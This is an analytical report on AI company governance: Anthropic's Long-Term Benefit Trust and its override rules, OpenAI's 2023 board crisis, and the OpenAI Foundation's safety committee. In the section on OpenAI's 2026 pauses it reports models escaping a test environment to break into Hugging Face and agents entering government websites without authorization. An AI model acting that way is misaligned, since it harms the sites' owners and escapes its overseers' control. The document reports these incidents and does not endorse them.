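Amazon and Google can't vote at Anthropic, but they can pressure its managers through contracts, funding and the government. Those managers answer to a board of seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a small group of outsiders known as trustees, elects four of them. The trustees hold no Anthropic stock, so they wouldn't personally lose money if a supplier carried out a threat to the company's share price. In principle, they could replace directors who gave in to such a threat.

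How well this works depends on what the trustees can do alone and who can overrule them. For three years outsiders had to guess at much of this, because Anthropic kept the trust's founding agreement private. On October 22, 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, still described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus; Rijo lists it as Exhibit 99.1.

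### The trustees

Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would start electing directors in 2023. Anthropic announced the final version, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in September 2023, after its board had spent a year looking for the first five trustees. The board chose Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures. The trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms.

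Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the existing trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views before appointing a new trustee. The trustees make the final choice. The short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who isn't working out, but also one who is merely stubborn.

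Shah is the only one of the first five members still on the trust. The table lists the members as of late October 2026, based on Kahn (2026), *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*.

| Trustee | Background | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | 2025 |
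| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 |
| Vacant since August 2026 | – | – |

Two of the four trustees have advised the government on defense. Fontaine spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, a Pentagon advisory group, which Anthropic mentioned when it announced his appointment. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on defense and technology. People with that experience can judge the Pentagon's claims better than most, but they may also be more likely to believe them.

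The trust has less expertise in AI safety than it started with. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, who was concerned that the trust had lost its two AI safety experts without replacing them. Kingston thinks the current trustees cover foreign policy and economic disruption well but the danger of losing control of AI less well. Bernanke did, however, endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Mowshowitz also calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The lack of safety expertise matters more for model releases than for military limits, since the Pentagon dispute was largely about the law and who should decide, which a national security expert and a former central banker can judge as well as an AI safety expert could.

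The trustees own no Anthropic stock, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Even a generous fee for serving would be worth the same whether or not Anthropic won a military contract. But trustees have other jobs, and think tanks and charities often take donations from large companies, so a trustee's employer might receive money from an investor.

Trustees may also want to work for Anthropic, which would give them a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). In August, Kahn reports, Cuéllar left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee, but a waiting period between the two roles would reduce the problem.

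### What the Class T share can do

The trust's formal power comes from a single share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share generally lets the trust elect and remove its four directors but gives it no vote on general shareholder matters.

The trustees also have a right to advance notice. In the 2023 design, Anthropic had to tell them before the board took certain actions that might materially affect the company's business or organization. Anthropic called these rules "protective provisions." Provisions of that name usually give venture capital firms a veto, but the ones Anthropic described required only notice.

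The report in Bilanz nevertheless says the trust can block important decisions. loops found that, under the charter in force in early October 2026, Anthropic could convert the trust's own share, which is Class T stock, into ordinary stock only if the trust consented. That is a real veto, but to block most other decisions the trust would presumably have to elect directors who will vote no.

Anthropic would surely have to notify the trustees of a sale of the company. It might not have to notify them of a contract that dropped the limit on autonomous weapons, because their right to notice covers actions by the board, and executives may be able to sign such a contract without a board vote. Without notice, the trustees would have to suspect something before they could ask about it. Morley and colleagues write that trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's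 purpose, but that the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect confidential customer information. A military running Claude on secret data would have more of this information than most customers.

The trustees don't write the usage policy or approve model releases. The prospectus explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In 2023, Anthropic had likewise said it expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions and concentrate on extreme risks, for example by making sure that its leaders had reasons to test future models for catastrophic dangers before racing to release them.

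Even the board's role in a release is unclear. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board. If executives don't have to defer, a trustee who opposes a release must persuade the directors to intervene, and the directors must then overrule the executives.

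The trust has some influence over the board's work on safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names two members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The trust elected both. Its control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

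### A majority that lasted 38 days

In 2023 the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and Anthropic promised that this would grow to a majority within four years. On April 14, 2026, the company announced that Narasimhan's appointment had given the trust's directors a majority. That majority ended 38 days later, on May 22, when Jay Kreps, another director the trust had elected, stepped down.

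The seat was still empty on October 7, when loops described the board. For those four and a half months, the board had the trust's three directors and three others. The charter let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie, so his side would have won if the board had split between the two groups. During this period, the government shut down Fable 5, and a federal appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's designations. Anthropic was preparing the share structure for its listing, which changed who could overrule the trust.

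For part of that time, the trust itself had only three trustees, from Cuéllar's departure in August until Stubbs joined in October. Good candidates are hard to find, since they must understand AI or government, own none of the stock and accept a job that may put them in conflict with one of the world's most valuable companies. But the delay mattered, because an empty seat left the deciding vote with the person the directors were supposed to oversee.

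Outsiders also had trouble working out which directors the trust had chosen. Kingston noted that Anthropic's February announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention the trust. Kingston first concluded from April's announcement that the trust must have chosen Liddell, then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei as one of the trust's choices. The October list by loops put Liddell, not Amodei, in one of the trust's seats. The trust exists partly to reassure the public, so it should make its choices easier to follow.

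### Who can overrule the trustees

Morley and colleagues set out three ways to change the trust or its powers under the 2023 design:

- the trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change
- the trustees and the directors could agree on one, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board
- a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees

The provision letting a supermajority change the trust alarmed people who wanted a strong trust, because it seemed to let investors abolish the body meant to restrain them. Anthropic called it a "failsafe" because it considered the trust an experiment and wanted a way to fix mistakes even if the trustees refused to cooperate. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have learned more and the stakes would be higher.

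Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated fact-checking record, puts the threshold before November 2025 at 75% of the voting power, excluding non-voting preferred stock. Majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock were an alternative to meeting that threshold. By the time of the listing, the threshold was reportedly 85%.

If Amazon's and Google's shares had no votes, they could not have counted toward either percentage, so the two companies could neither force nor block a change. Amazon's convertible notes also carried no votes. The alternative route might have given both companies some role if it counted non-voting preferred stock, but they would still have needed the founders' support.

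At the listing, they held a combined 28% of the company. If their shares had carried votes, they would have needed support from about two-thirds of the remaining shares to reach 75%, and from almost four-fifths to reach 85%.

Blocking a change would have been much easier. Under the 75% rule, any group with more than 25% could block a change, and the two companies together had enough. Under the 85% rule, a group needed just over 15%, so Amazon, with 14.6%, would have been less than half a point short.

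Excluding Amazon's and Google's shares from the vote made it easier for the other shareholders to override the trust. If all shares had voted, the others, with 72%, could not have reached the 75% threshold without at least one of the two companies, so Amazon and Google together could have blocked an attempt to abolish the trust. With their 28% excluded, holders of 54% of the company could reach the 75% threshold, and holders of about 61% could reach the 85% one. But an investor with a veto could have sold its consent, as OpenAI suggested Microsoft might do during OpenAI's reorganization, so the trust is probably better off without such a veto.

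The rule for overruling the trust changed with the listing, and according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can now do it. The founders vote through their Class F share and the employees through Class E stock, which Popular AI says carries votes only on specified protections. An employee who joins a competitor loses this stock, Rijo reports, so a rival can't gather votes by hiring Anthropic's staff.

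| Period | Who could overrule the trust | Could Amazon and Google force a change? | Could they block one? | If their shares had voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2025 | Holders of 75% of the counted votes, or the founders and preferred stockholders | No | No, at least under the 75% route | Together they could have blocked the 75% route |
| Before the listing | Reportedly, holders of 85% of the votes | No | No, if the rule still left out non-voting stock | Together they could have blocked a change, but neither could have alone |
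| Since the listing | The founders and employees together | No | No | A vote in general elections would not change this |

The percentages in the last column are based on Amazon's and Google's stakes at the listing, which were probably larger than in 2023. The two companies also have no obvious way to block a change through a separate class vote, because ending the trust would affect every stockholder in the same way.

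Stokel-Walker describes Anthropic's structure as very hard to change because several groups would have to agree. That is true for outsiders, but the difficulty for the founders depends on how easily they can persuade their own staff.

Disagreement among the founders might make it harder. According to Popular AI, if a majority of the continuing founders can't agree on how to vote, their share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. The public and the investment funds would then have much more influence than usual. Amazon and Google still wouldn't have a vote, but a fund that bought their Anthropic shares would.

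### The objection that the trust is powerless

In 2024 Stein-Perlman suggested that the trust might have no real power. The trust was supposed to act against people with enormous sums at stake, but the document setting out its powers was secret and might plainly allow investors to override the trustees whenever they liked. This could be true even if Anthropic's leaders hadn't planned it, because rules that hold up against such people are difficult to write even in good faith.

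The objection was stronger because outsiders also didn't know who held the stock that would count toward a supermajority, or how easily Anthropic could create more votes. A high threshold is little protection if a few investors hold most of the eligible shares. OpenAI's board had also just shown that directors can have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last.

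Stein-Perlman also worried about who could enforce the trust. Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue trustees for neglecting their duties. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which has a goal instead of beneficiaries, so someone else must have the right to sue. Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic has this right, as do groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough, but members of the public don't.

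If that rule counts equity regardless of votes, Amazon and Google might be able to sue under it, arguing that the trustees had ignored stockholders' financial interests, which the trust's purpose requires them to consider. The claim would be hard to win against trustees who had weighed those interests and decided that a safety limit mattered more. The required holding period would also block a fund that bought shares just to sue. But even a weak lawsuit could worry part-time trustees, and suing is the most direct legal way for a non-voting investor to put pressure on the trust.

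The trust's defenders see it as a backstop, meant to keep the company committed to its mission over many years, and they don't expect the trustees to intervene often. They have pointed out that Anthropic consulted the trustees on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for testing and safeguarding dangerous models. The trustees also received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company released it.

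This shows that the trustees were better informed than critics had assumed. It doesn't answer the objection, because the company can consult the trustees and still decide against them. Another defense compares Anthropic with OpenAI. Fortune (2026) described a paper that presented Anthropic as the better model, even though a supermajority of Anthropic's investors still had what the article called a "kill switch" when the company filed for its listing.

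The 2026 filings settle much of this question. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, which is substantial power. In the October charter, loops found no provision for other shareholders to override the trust, so the override had to come from the trust agreement. Amazon and Google, the companies that most worried critics, have no part in the new rule. Stein-Perlman's fear that investors with defense business could vote the trust out of existence looks wrong.

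The broader concern is stronger, because the trust can't do much to the founders if their employees support them, and founders with loyal employees are the people most likely to run Anthropic for years. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a role was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Frazier thought the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could have helped preserve the mission or made the trustees less independent. The override, which protects the company if the trust goes wrong, likewise protects the founders even when the trust is working as intended.

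### Removing directors in a crisis

Suppose Amazon threatened to withhold new computing capacity unless Anthropic dropped its limit on autonomous weapons, and the board told executives to comply. The trustees would first have to learn of the decision, through their right to be notified, a friendly director or the news. They would then have to agree among themselves, and the four of them could split two to two.

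If the trustees agreed, they could probably remove all four of their directors in a day, unless the trust's own agreement required more notice or consultation. Delaware law lets stockholders act by signing a written consent instead of holding a meeting, unless the charter says otherwise, and the trust has only one share to sign for.

Finding replacements would take longer. The trustees left Kreps's seat empty for months in calmer conditions, and few qualified people would join a board during such a fight. Vacancies would hurt the trustees most, because removing four directors without naming successors would leave only three, two of whom are Dario and Daniela Amodei. The trustees would need all four replacements ready, and all four would have to vote together to outvote the other three.

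The new board could restore the limit, or replace a chief executive who refused to apply it. A board decision binds the executives, unlike a vote of the trustees.

The founders and employees could still reverse it by overruling the trust. At OpenAI in 2023, staff had to threaten to resign before the board reinstated the chief executive it had dismissed. Anthropic's staff have a legal way to get a similar result, provided the founders agree. They might use it if they believed the new board was about to make them lose the computers they work on. Most of them presumably also own ordinary stock, whose price would be falling at the time.

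Overruling the trustees takes both the founders and the staff, so the trustees need the support of only one group. If the founders gave in to Amazon and the staff disagreed, the staff could refuse to help overrule the trustees. In March, some investors thought Amodei couldn't give way to the Pentagon because employees would object, which suggests that this is a real possibility. The trust is weakest when a threat frightens both the founders and the staff. A supplier that provides enough of Anthropic's computing could make such a threat even if it owned no shares.

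The balance will shift when most of the founders leave and their special share disappears. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, and only one group will be up for election each year. This makes it hard for a new shareholder to take over the board quickly. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. The company has also planned for someone without its commitment to humanity acquiring the Class T stock. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the rules that protect the company's public purpose.

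### What the trustees did in 2026

The trust's most visible actions in 2026 were appointments. Liddell joined the board on February 13, eleven days before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei the ultimatum. Talks with the Pentagon had been difficult since the previous autumn, and a director who had worked for Trump might have helped, but Anthropic had many other reasons to want someone with Washington experience. No public account describes Liddell's part in the dispute.

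No trustee is publicly known to have intervened in that dispute either. This is weak evidence about the trust's strength, because Anthropic's leaders wanted to keep both limits and the trustees had no reason to intervene unless they disagreed. The trust may have helped just by making Amodei harder to remove. A better test would be a case where the founders wanted to drop a limit and the trustees wanted to keep it.

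Anthropic's decision in February to drop its public, unilateral commitments to pause development comes closer to such a case. The trustees were supposed to have a voice in changes of this kind. The trust did not yet have a majority on the board, so its directors could not have stopped the change without help from another director. Nobody outside the company knows whether they wanted to. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic still won't slow down at the frontier unless the rest of the industry does too.

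The trustees may have agreed that a promise to pause unilaterally made little sense while competitors kept going. If so, the trust worked as intended, and Anthropic still ended up with a weaker commitment. The trust's purpose includes balancing stockholders' interests against the public's, so the trustees don't have to prefer the more cautious option. This applies to military limits too, since a trustee could sincerely conclude that a clause allowing all lawful uses was good for the country.

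In April the company was more cautious and gave its Mythos model to only a small group of partners. If Anthropic followed its usual practice, the trustees saw reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards before the release. They may have encouraged limiting it, or executives may have decided to do so without prompting. The trust also gained its majority on the board that month, but there is no evidence that either event led to the other.

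The trustees have a regular place to comment in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress in five areas, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits, and ends with a commentary from the trust. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take" the company's progress "on faith." The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so including their commentary is a sensible way to address that concern.

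The commentary is a limited check on the company because it takes up two pages at most, in a report that Anthropic writes and publishes once a year. If executives dropped a limit on military use in March, the public might not learn of a trustee's objection until long after the military had started using the model in new ways. A trustee could resign in protest, but the remaining trustees would fill the seat. Neither Anthropic nor Morley and colleagues mentioned a right to publish objections when they described the trust in 2023.

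## OpenAI's nonprofit control and safety committee

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman and agreed within five days to take him back. This is still the only full test of an AI lab's board that was legally free to ignore its investors. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, have never had a public fight with that company's founders or investors. No evidence connects the OpenAI dispute to military work, but directors who defended a limit on military use against a determined investor might face similar pressure.

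### Five days in November 2023

At the time, a nonprofit with six directors controlled OpenAI's commercial business. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held two of the seats. The other four directors, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, formed a majority and could dismiss Altman without anyone else's permission.

The most detailed record of what followed comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused OpenAI and Microsoft of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. A jury ruled against Musk in May 2026. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, but they are a partial record because Musk's side selected many of them to support its claims.

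On Thursday, November 16, the four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would take over as interim chief executive. On Friday she phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. The board announced only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. By that night, Brockman, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers had resigned.

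On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea, and by evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team and matching their pay and the stock OpenAI had promised them would cost about $25 billion. That comes to roughly $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 or so employees.

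On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues. Nadella later testified that he hadn't wanted this outcome but that losing them to a competitor would have been worse. According to Courthouse News, he was trying to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new AI company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

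On Monday, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Nadella began to call publicly for changes to OpenAI's governance. That evening, Jones (2023) quoted him in *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* as saying, "Surprises are bad."

By Tuesday the argument was mostly about who would sit on the new board. Altman texted Microsoft's executives to ask for their views, and GeekWire later obtained a version of the messages with most of the names visible. Nadella and Scott opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

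Altman then proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Summers too risky. Altman asked whether Microsoft could "live with it," and Nadella asked for Summers's phone number. OpenAI announced the deal that night.

GeekWire compares Microsoft's role to a "shadow veto," which seems a little too strong. Microsoft didn't get its way on Summers, and nobody it suggested joined the board at first, although Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella suggested, joined later. Nadella testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored him. Still, Microsoft had no vote and was commenting on candidates while the nonprofit was choosing its board. Its known objections were about competition and temperament. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Microsoft's suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he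 didn't think safety was the problem.

The old board won some concessions. Meyer (2023) noted the next day, in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, that D'Angelo kept his seat, while Altman did not immediately regain his and had to accept an internal investigation. But Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and its decision to fire Altman was reversed within a week.

### Why legal power was not enough

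The directors had the right to choose who ran OpenAI, but they couldn't make anyone work there. Most of the company's value was in its staff, who preferred Altman.

Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to leave believable. Microsoft also held a license to OpenAI's technology, so researchers could have continued much of their work there. They could still have resigned without Microsoft, but Altman would have needed time to raise money and find computing power for a new company, and some of them would probably have decided to stay. If the staff had not been willing to follow Altman, Microsoft would have gained only a few famous people, and the board would have kept most of the company.

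Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The company would have been worth far less without its chief executive or most of its researchers, so the sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back at OpenAI rather than just follow him elsewhere. It is impossible to say how many would have signed without the sale, since many were loyal to Altman anyway.

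The board made all of this easier. It barely explained the dismissal and went through two interim chief executives in three days. Nadella, in court, called its handling of the dismissal "amateur city". He had an interest in that view, but it seems fair. If the board had published its evidence and found a successor whom the staff respected, it might have kept enough people to hold out.

Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School and his co-author Idan Reiter draw a harsher lesson, arguing that the directors endangered investors' money and defeated their own aim (described in Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). The directors didn't trust Altman to run a safe company, but he stayed while they and several leading safety researchers left. This is a fair criticism of what the board did, but it doesn't follow that every board in its position would fail. If the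 staff had agreed with the directors, Microsoft would have had hardly anyone to hire.

### What Microsoft could block

Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but it had a say over OpenAI's structure. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that GeekWire examined, "Major Decisions" needed the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the money. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of them on its own.

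Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that these rights covered OpenAI's plan to become a public benefit corporation. These rights are probably the veto that the CMA did not name in its published decision.

Microsoft and OpenAI signed an outline agreement in September 2025 and finished the deal in October. Microsoft got its stake in the new company and a large cloud contract, but gave up some control over military sales. According to the companies' joint announcement, OpenAI could now offer its models to US national security customers on any company's cloud. An investor that wanted to steer OpenAI's military work would have had good reason to keep that control. None of the published terms gives Microsoft a say over OpenAI's usage policy.

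### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI's first plan, in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The plan could proceed only if the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, did not object. Both supervise charities, and Delaware's also represents the people a nonprofit exists to help, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity." After both attorneys general pressed the company, it agreed to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control.

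The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but those carry no ordinary votes.) Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new stock whose holders can vote on directors.

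The memorandum describes the power to appoint directors as "sole," but not the power to remove them, so other shareholders may also be able to remove directors. That would let them disrupt the board but not take it over, because the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

The conditions are stricter on safety than anything in Anthropic's charter. When OpenAI's directors decide "safety and security issues," they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, which Anthropic's directors have to weigh. Applied to the break-even condition, this rule requires them to ignore both Microsoft's possible loss of defense profit and the cost to OpenAI of keeping a limit.

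The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but can attend all board meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

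| Who | Main powers | Weak points |
|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI Foundation's board | Appoints and removes the company's directors; can block a sale or a change of mission | Nine of its 11 members also sit on the company's board |
| The Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Its members work part-time, and the contract that sets out its approval right is private |
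| The company's board | Runs the business, and may consider only the mission on safety and security | OpenAI has not explained what counts as a safety or security issue |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia | Can bargain through their contracts and future investments | They can't appoint directors |
| The two attorneys general | Receive notice of major changes; California can take disputes over its agreement to court | They could agree to looser terms later |

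OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or weakens its own shares. An investor that persuaded OpenAI's managers to get rid of the Foundation would therefore still have to deal with the attorney general. No public official has a comparable role with Anthropic's trust. But the OpenAI Foundation's board can choose to give up its controlling shares, and California's agreement with OpenAI can end if both sides consent. Fried told Gioino that if the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public, he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes.

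In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the restructuring plan, called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal.

### Whether the Foundation can use its powers

By the following September the coalition was more worried. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to give away money (Not For Private Gain (2026)). The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's case that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." This description is strange because the nonprofit's committee can overrule the company on safety.

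The overlap between the boards is the larger problem. When the Foundation's directors review a decision by the company's board, most of them are reviewing their own decision. Both attorneys general required at least one more director, besides Kolter, who would serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met the one-year deadline by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was once one of Anthropic's trustees, on September 9, 2026, according to the critical *OpenAI Report Card*. (California's wording calls for a "current" Foundation director, which could mean somebody already on the board in 2025, but the report card's authors accept that Christiano counts.)

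Christiano also joined the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Having said this publicly on the first day as a director, Christiano is unlikely to approve everything.

None of the 11 directors works for Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia, but several have other business interests in OpenAI. Not For Private Gain points out that the two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Such directors might want OpenAI's products to stay available and cheap, but they have no obvious reason to protect Microsoft's defense contracts.

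Fried argues that the directors are hardly more constrained than those of 2023, and that they seem safe only because Altman picked them. Text messages from 2023 show that the remaining directors and Microsoft were also involved in choosing the first replacements, which complicates the second point. But Fried is right that a structure has to work after the current directors leave.

If the Foundation dismissed Altman again, Microsoft would find it much harder to rescue him in the same way. The 2023 estimate of $25 billion was a bit under a third of OpenAI's value at the time. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in 2026, and the same fraction of that would be about $250 billion. OpenAI also now buys computing from several companies, so its staff would have no single obvious supplier to join. But employees who have already sold some of their shares can afford to resign even if no one matches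 their stock. The directors would be in a better position than in 2023 only if they had persuaded much of the staff first.

### The committee and the pauses of 2026

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay models twice. In many other cases, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. Kolter said OpenAI's management had not pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain. This is better evidence of a working safety body than anyone has published about Anthropic's trust. The evidence would be stronger if Kolter had said which models the committee delayed, for how long and why, because managers have little reason to fight a delay of a few days.

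The committee's part in OpenAI's larger pauses is much less clear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7 it announced it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in an upcoming model called Astra. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

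Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the latest models the company meant to release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions the committee.

OpenAI's rules suggest that managers made the decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI had already committed in the framework to halt development of a model with critical abilities until suitable safeguards were in place, so its leaders didn't need an order from the committee to pause. The committee's one announced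 role was to oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in.

In September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after admitting that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. On September 28 it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes that decision to concerns among OpenAI's researchers and quotes the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Again, neither OpenAI nor the reporters mentioned the safety committee.

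The committee may still have influenced these decisions. Kolter says it often causes delays just by asking questions, which a company announcement might not mention. Christiano had joined the committee less than three weeks before OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But the public evidence suggests that the decisions came from staff and managers, and decisions that management already favored don't show whether the committee can stop a decision it opposes.

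The pauses do provide some evidence about investors. OpenAI wrote that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing bill for the work it covered. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all lose money when a model arrives late, but none is known to have objected.

In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed addressed an open letter to the committee and two other internal bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. Whoever is right, a committee of part-time directors learns about most problems from the staff, so it needs them to feel free to talk.

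### From a military ban to a Pentagon contract

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned all "military and warfare" uses. The company removed those words when it rewrote the policy on January 10, as The Intercept reported two days later. The new policy still banned using OpenAI's models to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said some national security work fit its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

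The change came seven weeks after OpenAI and its new board agreed on Altman's return, and that timing could suggest Microsoft was behind it. Microsoft had a motive. It had offered OpenAI's models to government customers on its cloud since June 2023. In October 2023 it gave the Pentagon a presentation on possible military uses of the models, according to documents The Intercept later published.

However, Microsoft sold the models under its own terms and had been seeking Pentagon business while OpenAI's ban was in force. Microsoft needed the change less than OpenAI did, because OpenAI couldn't openly seek military customers until it removed the ban from its policy. The private messages GeekWire describes cover revenue, cloud computing and board seats, and none mentions the military policy.

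Microsoft may have had a more indirect effect. Murati testified that in 2022 Altman told her OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to keep receiving investment from Microsoft, and OpenAI enlarged its sales team in response. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft set a goal of a $92 billion return in planning documents from early 2023. A lab that must increase revenue to keep its funding will find every large customer more attractive, including the military, even if the investor never mentions military work. This is the best-documented case of an investor using staged funding to change what a lab worked on, though the change was toward increasing sales in general.

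OpenAI's military business grew after the ban ended. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million, and a month later gave Anthropic one with the same ceiling. On February 27, 2026, hours after Hegseth's post about Anthropic, Altman announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

OpenAI published parts of the contract the next day. The contract let the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", wording that Anthropic had refused to accept without exceptions. OpenAI also said that under the agreement its technology would not be used to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud and not on weapons, keep control of its safety filters, and involve employees with security clearances.

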